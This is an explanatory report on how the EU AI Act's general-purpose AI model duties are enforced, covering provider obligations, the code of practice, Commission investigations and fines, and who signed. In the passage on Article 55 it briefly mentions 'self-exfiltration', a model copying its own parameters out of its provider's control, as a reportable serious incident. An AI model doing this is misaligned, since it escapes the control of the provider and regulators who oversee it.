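# Enforcement of the EU's general-purpose AI rules and the effect of signing the code of practice

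## The duties on general-purpose AI providers and the code of practice

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models inside those products and the companies that supply the models. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has sole power to enforce Chapter V and acts through its AI Office.

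A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The Act's definition contains no number, so a company could not easily tell from it whether its own model counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. A model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that much computation. The rule has exceptions, such as a speech-transcription model trained with ten times that much computation, which meets both criteria but does not count because it performs only one task. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of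 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines.

The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges money and wherever it is based. A developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU market. Anyone who then builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead. The Commission interprets the rules to mean that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. It acknowledges that few modifications reach that level today.

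A model with systemic risk is one of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51 of the Act's current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the law presumes that a model belongs to this class once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the guidelines' figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

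### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official web copy of that article as it stood in July 2026, lists four duties.

A provider must write and keep up to date technical documentation for each model, covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The provider keeps this documentation and hands it over if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the European Commission also lists the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption among the contents.

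The provider must also supply separate documents, without being asked, to downstream developers, the companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The documents must give these developers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enough information to meet their own duties under the Act. They cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

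The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rightholders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis on which model training depends. Under the policy, the provider must identify and respect these opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. One policy can cover all of a provider's models.

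The fourth document is a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, written to a template from the AI Office. It is the only one of the four that the provider must publish.

Under Article 54, providers established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before they place a model on the EU market. According to Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, the representative's tasks include verifying that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has fulfilled its other duties.

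### What models with systemic risk add

The first of the extra duties is to notify the Commission. Under Article 52, a provider must do this within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition usually applies first, because companies allocate computing resources long before a large training run and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. A notification can therefore be due before the model exists. The provider reports the compute figure to two significant digits, and the guidelines allow an error of 30%.

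For models near the 10^25 threshold, the rules on which computation counts can decide which side they fall on. Computation used to generate private synthetic training data counts, including data the provider later discards, but computation used to test the finished model does not. If a provider distils a model from a larger "parent" model, meaning it trains the new model to reproduce the parent's behaviour, the computation used to train the parent does not count either. A very capable model could therefore fall below the threshold because most of the computation went into training its parent. The Commission's power to designate models is one way to address this.

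When a provider notifies the Commission that its model exceeds the threshold, it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission has ruled out the argument that the company's safeguards have already dealt with the danger. Safeguards count towards the duty to reduce risk but do not remove the model from the systemic-risk class. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision.

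Article 55 then requires four things of the provider, which Eduverse reproduces from the consolidated Act:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing the model, from releasing it or from its use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
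- keep both the model and the physical infrastructure that houses it adequately secure against cyberattack.

These duties continue after a model's release. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that gives the model its general abilities, and expects providers to keep assessing risks from then until the model is no longer in use. It also interprets "serious incident" to include major security breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control.

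### What open-source models escape

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities, supply documents to downstream developers or appoint an authorised representative. The reasoning behind these exemptions is that open release already makes a model transparent. Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the training data or whose rights the developer respected. If an open-source model carries systemic risk, the exemptions no longer apply and its provider has the same duties as the provider of a closed model.

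The exemption is narrower than everyday use of "open source" might suggest. Anyone must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider has to publish the parameters along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. In the guidelines the Commission gives examples of licence terms that forfeit the exemption:

- a restriction to research or non-commercial use;
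- a requirement to buy an extra licence once a product passes a certain number of monthly users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A provider also loses the open-source exemption if it charges for the model, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements to users there. Selling optional support does not affect the exemption. The Commission also allows narrow safety clauses that bar dangerous uses, provided they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups of users.

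### Three dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The year between the first two dates comes from Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. Article 113 makes Chapter V apply a year earlier, but not the provisions on investigating model providers, and it expressly excludes Article 101, on fines for those providers, from the earlier date. For twelve months, providers had binding duties that nobody could enforce, although the Commission could already designate models and rule on providers' objections to their classification.

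Suppose a company released one model in June 2025 and a second, trained from scratch, in September 2025. The September model needed its documentation, copyright policy and training summary on the day of release. If its training used more than 10^25 operations and was already under way on 2 August 2025, the company should also have notified the Commission by 16 August, before the release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine the company for failing to meet any of these requirements. The company has until 2 August 2027 to meet them for the June model, even if both models are used in the same product.

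The example depends on the September release being "trained from scratch". In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it applies the 2027 date to older models throughout that lifecycle. If the September release were only the June model with further training, it would seem to keep the June model's later deadline, however much it had improved. A provider relying on this takes some risk, because the Commission's interpretation is non-binding and no court has tested it. In August 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini advised providers to establish which date applies to each of their models and to write down why.

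Even after the later deadline, the Commission will not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them "unlearn" data where that is impossible, or where retrieving information about old training data would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the public summary.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, did not change the dates for general-purpose models. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement was due to begin, and postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It amended both articles that contain the dates for general-purpose models, but left the relevant provisions, Article 111(3) and point (b) of Article 113, as they were. The consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces still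 contains the 2025 and 2027 dates and the general date of 2 August 2026.

A new grace period gives some providers until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It applies to systems already on the market and concerns an article outside Chapter V, so it does not give providers more time to meet the duties in that chapter.

### The code of practice

The AI Act states the duties briefly and in general terms. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but Chapter V does not specify how. The legislators left that detail to a code of practice. A provider may show that it complies by following the code or by other adequate means.

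According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code in a process involving many interested parties, and each of its three chapters had its own authors. The code came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the 2 May deadline and about three weeks before the duties took effect. The deadline is still visible in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

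A code helps a provider only if the authorities find it adequate. When this code appeared, the Act made the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the EU's Member States, responsible for assessing whether it covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the Board confirmed that it does. Their finding applies to the text of the code and does not certify any company or model.

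The transparency chapter corresponds to the two documentation duties in Article 53. Signatories commit to documenting their models, and the chapter supplies a standard Model Documentation Form. The copyright chapter corresponds to the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. Among other things, signatories commit to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not collect. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Those signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage such risks, and a Model Report on each model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists both among the documents that providers submit through the EU's secure transfer system.

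The code does not cover every duty. The public summary of training content has its own template. Following the code does not replace notification under Article 52 or appointing an authorised representative under Article 54, so a company could follow every chapter and still break the Act by failing to notify.

The AI Omnibus left the code in place but changed how codes are assessed and approved. It moved assessment from the AI Office to the Commission as a whole, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by legal act and so give it general validity across the EU, a power the Commission had never used on this code. Such approval was not strictly necessary because, according to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. Under that presumption, whoever meets an official standard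 is taken to meet the duties it covers. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, which remains from the earlier wording, but the preamble makes clear that a code assessed as adequate is enough. Providers can rely on it until it is replaced by a harmonised standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request.

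## How the Commission investigates and fines a provider

The Commission can demand documents from a provider, test its model, require it to change or withdraw the model, and fine it. Articles 88 to 93 of the AI Act contain the investigative powers, and Article 101 contains the power to fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and, unlike the guidelines, is binding law. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

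### What starts a case

The AI Office can open a case on its own initiative. Article 89 tasks it with monitoring providers, including whether they follow a code of practice they have adopted. Several outside groups can also alert it to problems.

Downstream developers ("downstream providers" in the Act) may complain that the provider of the model they use has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission published its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) two days before enforcement began. Complainants must give their names, explain why they qualify and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. People with a professional connection to a provider may be able to use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

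Members of the public have no comparable channel. An author who suspects that a provider ignored an opt-out from data mining is not a downstream provider, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, suggests complaining to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products in a Member State. Article 85 allows anyone to do this, and Article 88 allows the authority to ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers when the authority needs this for its own work. The institute acknowledges that it is unclear whether Article 85 covers complaints about models.

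The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, which would be 31 on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to act on it or close it, so a request for more information can delay the decision. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of the panel's members support doing so.

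### Dialogue before formal powers

Since 2025, the AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues, in which it informally assesses a provider's practices and discusses how to improve them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue, and probably intensify, after August 2026. The AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

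The Act allows the AI Office to start a structured dialogue, a formal conversation with the provider, before the Commission requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. Before a request for access, for example, the Office can ask how the provider tested the model internally and what safeguards it has in place.

Both kinds of dialogue are optional for the Commission, so a provider cannot insist on one before the Commission uses its formal powers. The Act only partly requires those powers to be used in a fixed order, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), a Lawfare article, describes them as designed to escalate in sequence. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, and the Commission may demand mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation. But the Commission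 can fine a provider for breaking a duty without first evaluating the model or demanding mitigation.

### Requests for information

The Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for a provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

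Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation sets a minimum time for the provider to answer. The Commission may extend its deadline if the provider asks before it expires and gives good reasons. Replying at the last minute is risky because an electronic document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. If the Commission cannot open the file or verify its electronic signature, the document counts as not received, but the sender gets a chance to correct the problem.

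Article 101 permits the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a request, and neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires the Commission to make a second request first. However, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before imposing any fine.

### Evaluating the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation, and the AI Office must consult the AI Board before using either. The AI Office may check whether the provider of any general-purpose model complies with the Act if the information already gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only in models with systemic risk, and it can do so without first requesting information.

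Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model, and through other technical means "including source code". The implementing regulation is much more specific. It allows the Commission to demand the model's weights (its parameters) and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also need to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that.

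The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the components, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. It can set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond and how many queries it must handle. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which the provider could use to work out what the Commission was testing for.

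Independent experts may carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can recruit them through an open call, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph considers the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models very small, and many of the obvious candidates may have worked for the companies that build them. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

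### Measures up to recall

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

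The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that fails to comply with one can face a fine.

The power to require compliance does not mention Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk, so the Commission apparently could not use it to make a provider run the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. It could fine the provider for skipping the tests, or evaluate the model itself and demand mitigation if the results were worrying enough. Article 93 sets no condition for a recall beyond the general test of what is necessary and appropriate.

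Under Article 93, only the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If these would address the risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

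The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Article 101 does not list breach of a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission could fine a provider for a breach only if it also falls under one of the listed grounds.

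In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find, on first examination, that the evidence points to an infringement. Interim measures appear in the implementing regulation but not in Articles 88 to 93 or Article 101 of the Act. A provider might therefore argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators did not grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability.

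### Preliminary findings and the provider's reply

The Commission can open formal proceedings when it is considering a fine, and it may have used its investigative powers long before then. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them.

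Otherwise, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider gets at least 21 days to reply in writing. The March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with at most 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in length. The Commission can disregard anything that arrives late.

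At this stage, the provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. The provider receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. The full documents normally go only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has engaged and named to the Commission. These advisers may not show them to the provider. They have one week to ask the Commission to give the provider a non-confidential version of a further document, and the Commission agrees only in exceptional cases.

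The right of access does not cover internal documents or correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities. A provider whose case began with an alert from the panel might therefore never learn how the panel reached its view. The Commission may, however, disclose whatever it needs to prove the infringement.

### The fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It covers four kinds of conduct:

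- infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 does not specify which provisions are "relevant". The Future of Life Institute argues that they probably include the duties to notify the Commission, cooperate with authorities and appoint an authorised representative, as well as the main duties in Articles 53 and 55. If so, a company that failed to report a model above the 10^25 threshold could face a fine for that failure alone.

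The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
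| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

The maximum can therefore be much harsher for a small provider. In the consolidated text marked up by Osborne Clarke, Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at whichever of the two limits is lower, but that article does not cover general-purpose model providers. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million would face a maximum of €600,000 under the lower-limit rule and €15 million under Article 101. The Commission must still keep every fine proportionate, so a fine that large would be hard to defend.

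Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four kinds of conduct, so a model provider that refuses to hand over evidence of a breach risks the same maximum as for the breach itself. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access to a model, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the consolidated Act contains no such tier for model providers. The lower figures come from Article 99, where they apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to national authorities or certification bodies. The AI Omnibus extended them to information about AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

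When setting a fine within the maximum, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and proportionality. It must also take into account any binding commitments and commitments under a code of practice. Article 99 gives national authorities a longer list of factors, including the company's cooperation and whether it reported the infringement itself. Article 101, which governs the Commission's fines, mentions neither, although both could affect what counts as a proportionate fine.

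Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", which build up until a company complies, but it expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines. The AI Omnibus added an explicit power to impose periodic penalty payments in relation to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 101 has no similar wording, which suggests that the Commission cannot impose such payments on model providers.

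A provider can challenge its fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The court has unlimited jurisdiction over the decision, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Time limits and the year before enforcement

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years begin when it stops. Any step in the Commission's investigation, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period. The Commission nevertheless loses the power to fine after ten years. The time its decision spends before the Court of Justice does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it, and steps to collect the money restart that period too.

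For example, a provider might release a model in September 2025 without the required training summary and publish the summary in March 2027. The Commission would have until March 2032 to fine the provider. If it sent a request for information about the matter in January 2030, the deadline would move to January 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline, but not beyond March 2037 unless the case went to court.

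Part of that breach falls in the year before the Commission could enforce the duties. In paragraph 115 of its guidelines, the Commission states that from 2 August 2026 it "will enforce with fines compliance with all obligations" by providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". A provider whose breach continued into August 2026 can therefore be fined even though the breach began earlier. The guidelines do not specify whether the Commission will count the months before August 2026 towards the breach's duration, and so towards the size of the fine.

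It is less clear what happens if the provider corrected the breach before 2 August 2026. Paragraph 115 does not mention fines for such providers, and its focus on who is non-compliant "on that date" suggests that the Commission does not intend to pursue them. But the law contains no explicit exemption. Article 101 refers to a provider that "infringed" the Act, the duties were binding at the time, and the five-year limitation period does not exclude breaches from before August 2026.

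However, Article 101 did not apply when the conduct took place. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and a provider would argue that the same principle protects it from a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. That argument seems stronger, because the legislators deliberately delayed Article 101 while letting the duties apply. The question matters only for breaches of the duties themselves, because the Commission could not make formal requests for information, access or measures before August 2026.

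The guidelines also allow some leniency for providers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission will give "particular consideration" to their situation. It will also take into account that external evaluation of models is still a young field with inconsistent methods.

### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission has already enforced a similar law, the Digital Services Act, against some of the same companies. That law regulates online platforms, and the Commission supervises the largest ones directly, as it does model providers under the AI Act. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage in Article 101 of the AI Act.

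The duties of the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. On that precedent, formal proceedings would be a better early sign of determined enforcement than fines. But the AI Office prefers technical compliance dialogues, so enforcement will probably start more quietly, and outsiders will find it harder to judge what those dialogues achieve.

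The AI Office also has fewer people for this work than the Commission's platform team had, and that team brought years of experience from competition cases. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small. In a report Christoph cites, the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

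## What signing the code changes, and how non-signatories show compliance

The AI Office is too small to examine every provider equally closely, and the European Commission has announced that it will supervise providers differently depending on whether they follow the code of practice. To sign the code, a company emails a form to the AI Office. In its FAQ on signing, the Commission asks that someone who can bind the company, such as a senior executive, sign the form. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

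Signing the code changes how a provider shows that it meets its duties under Chapter V, but not the duties themselves. Some advantages of signing come from the Act, while others are policies that the Commission could change by amending its guidelines or website.

### What signatories gain

The most solid advantage of signing is that the Act accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board have already found the code adequate, so a signatory can concentrate on proving that it carried out the code's measures. A non-signatory must also persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate.

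A provider that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties the chapter covers, according to paragraph 94 of the European Commission's guidelines. Article 56 expressly allows only one kind of partial signature, in which a provider whose models carry no systemic risk limits itself to the duties in Article 53. Such a provider may also volunteer for the safety and security chapter, but the Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

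The promise of focused supervision rests mainly on Commission policy, not on the Act. In paragraph 94 of its guidelines, the Commission says it will focus enforcement on checking that providers that follow the code adhere to it. Article 89 makes monitoring adherence part of the AI Office's job, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but does not require the Office to concentrate on it. In a separate FAQ, the Commission tells providers to expect more predictability and less administrative work if they adhere. In both documents, it also promises "increased trust", which has no counterpart in the Act.

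The FAQ contains a further concession that is not in section 5.1 of the guidelines, which covers the effects of following a code. If a signatory has not implemented every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office "will not necessarily" conclude that it has broken the code. The Office will assume good faith and offer to help. The European Commission's reason is that the code was published only recently, in July 2025, and it gives cybersecurity measures as an example of what may take time. It sets no end date for the concession, but this reason was already weak by August 2026. In paragraph 115 of the guidelines, the Commission accepts that providers using alternative measures might also need time at first.

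Signing can also affect the size of a fine, but the Act and the guidelines differ on how. Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission must take into account commitments that a provider "made" in a code. Under paragraph 96 of the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments "implemented" in line with the code as a reason to reduce the fine.

If a company signs the code and then ignores it, the Commission must still consider the commitments it made, but Article 101 does not specify that they lower the fine. The Commission could decide that breaking them earns no reduction, or even that it makes the infringement worse. The company also gets no benefit under the guidelines, because it did not implement the code's measures. A company that implements the measures without signing has made no commitments in a code, so it cannot rely on this part of Article 101. Its efforts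 could still reduce the fine by making the infringement less grave.

### What signing does not give

Signing the code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states this correctly, and the legislators confirmed it a year later in recital 41 of the AI Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026). The code itself includes a disclaimer that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* notes. Some summaries wrongly suggest that signatories do get the presumption. For example, RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, states that providers who sign the code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the corresponding duties.

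The distinction would matter in a dispute. If a provider had met a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption of conformity. A signatory can only offer evidence of what it did and point out that the Commission considers the code adequate. The Commission then judges whether the provider has met its duties. It would be awkward for the Commission to fine a provider that had carried out every relevant measure in a code it had approved, so such a signatory has considerable practical protection. But the Commission's view of the code would not bind the Court of Justice.

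There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet. If the Commission requests one and it is late or unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt common specifications by legal act instead. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version. The FAQ does not explain whether a company that declines the update can keep relying on the old one.

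Companies that sign the code can also still be questioned by the Commission. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole code, about safety incidents.

### Whether breaking the code breaks the Act

Breaking a commitment in the code is not in itself a breach of the Act, and it is not among the four grounds for a fine in Article 101. This applies even to progress reports. Under Article 56, the AI Office "shall aim to ensure" that signatories report regularly on their progress. That wording puts the duty on the Office, so a signatory that fails to report as promised has probably not broken the law.

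A signatory that drops a measure can no longer use the code to show that it meets the corresponding duty. If it has no adequate substitute, it has probably infringed Article 53 or 55, and the Commission can fine it for that. A signatory that falsely claims, in reply to a formal request, to have implemented a measure could also face a fine for supplying misleading information.

Technology's Legal Edge notes that the code is not meant to create obligations beyond those in the Act, but Meta maintains that parts of it do. If Meta is right, a signatory could break those parts of the code without infringing the Act. Only the Court of Justice could settle the point authoritatively.

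### Who signed

The European Commission's list from September 2026 contains 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

In April, the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. Eight are no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, is new. On its page, the Commission gives no reason for the changes. All the large developers on the April list were still there in September.

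xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose to sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore has to use alternative adequate means for transparency and copyright. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI acknowledged that part of the Act and the code promotes AI safety. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Article 56 does not expressly provide for a company to sign the safety chapter alone, but the Commission has accepted xAI's choice.

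Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said this was because the code created legal uncertainties for developers and some of its measures went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He also argued that the code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

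Meta's complaint about uncertainty is a weak reason for refusing to sign, because a non-signatory knows even less about what the Commission will accept. Its claim that the code goes beyond the Act is a better reason. If that claim is correct, Meta can leave out the extra measures and still comply, although it has to convince the Commission that it does.

Some companies signed the code despite reservations about the Act. The Decoder reported that Google agreed to sign while warning that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. Mistral AI signed too, although it had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the Act by two years.

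Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The Office announced the taskforce on 2 February 2026 to promote consistent application of the code, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Membership is optional, but most signatories joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members have a chance to influence how the Office interprets the code, which non-signatories lack even though the Office may compare their measures with it.

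### How non-signatories show compliance

The Act requires a provider that does not follow the code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the European Commission assesses. The Act does not define "adequate". In paragraph 95 of its guidelines, the Commission adds that these providers will have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how the measures ensure compliance.

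The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, though a provider may use another method. In a gap analysis, the provider compares its own measures with those in the code and explains the differences. For example, a provider that protects its model's parameters with different technical controls from those in the code could describe both sets and supply test results showing that its own stop the same kinds of attack. If it has nothing comparable to one of the code's measures, it would need to argue that the Act does not require that measure. Neither section 5.1 nor the FAQ sets a format or a deadline for the report.

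The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's lifecycle. It expects to need more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model. The Commission can make such requests to any provider, including signatories, so the warning is only about how often it will.

The Commission expects all providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not they follow the code (paragraph 102). It also encourages informal cooperation while a model is still in training.

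### Three providers with the same weakness

Three hypothetical companies have models that carry systemic risk and differ only in what they have signed. Each lets far too many employees copy its model's parameters, and so fails to provide the adequate cybersecurity that Article 55 requires.

| | Signed the whole code | Signed only transparency and copyright | Signed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringes Article 55 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
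| Formula for the maximum fine | Same | Same | Same |
| Expected way to show adequate security | Safety and security chapter | Alternative adequate means | Alternative adequate means |
| Expected way to show compliance on documentation and copyright | Code | Code | Alternative adequate means |
| Commitments the Commission must consider when fixing a fine | All chapters, including the broken security commitment | Transparency and copyright only | None under the code |

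The full signatory could ask for a lower fine because it implemented its other safety commitments, but the guidelines offer no credit for the security commitment it broke. Signing could even hurt the company, because a fine requires intent or negligence, and a company that had agreed in writing to protect its model's parameters would struggle to argue that it did not know what was necessary.

A company that signed only the transparency and copyright chapters cannot use them to show that its security is adequate. If the Commission fines it for a security failure, the company might cite its copyright record when the amount is set. The guidelines do not rule this out, but that record has little to do with the failure.

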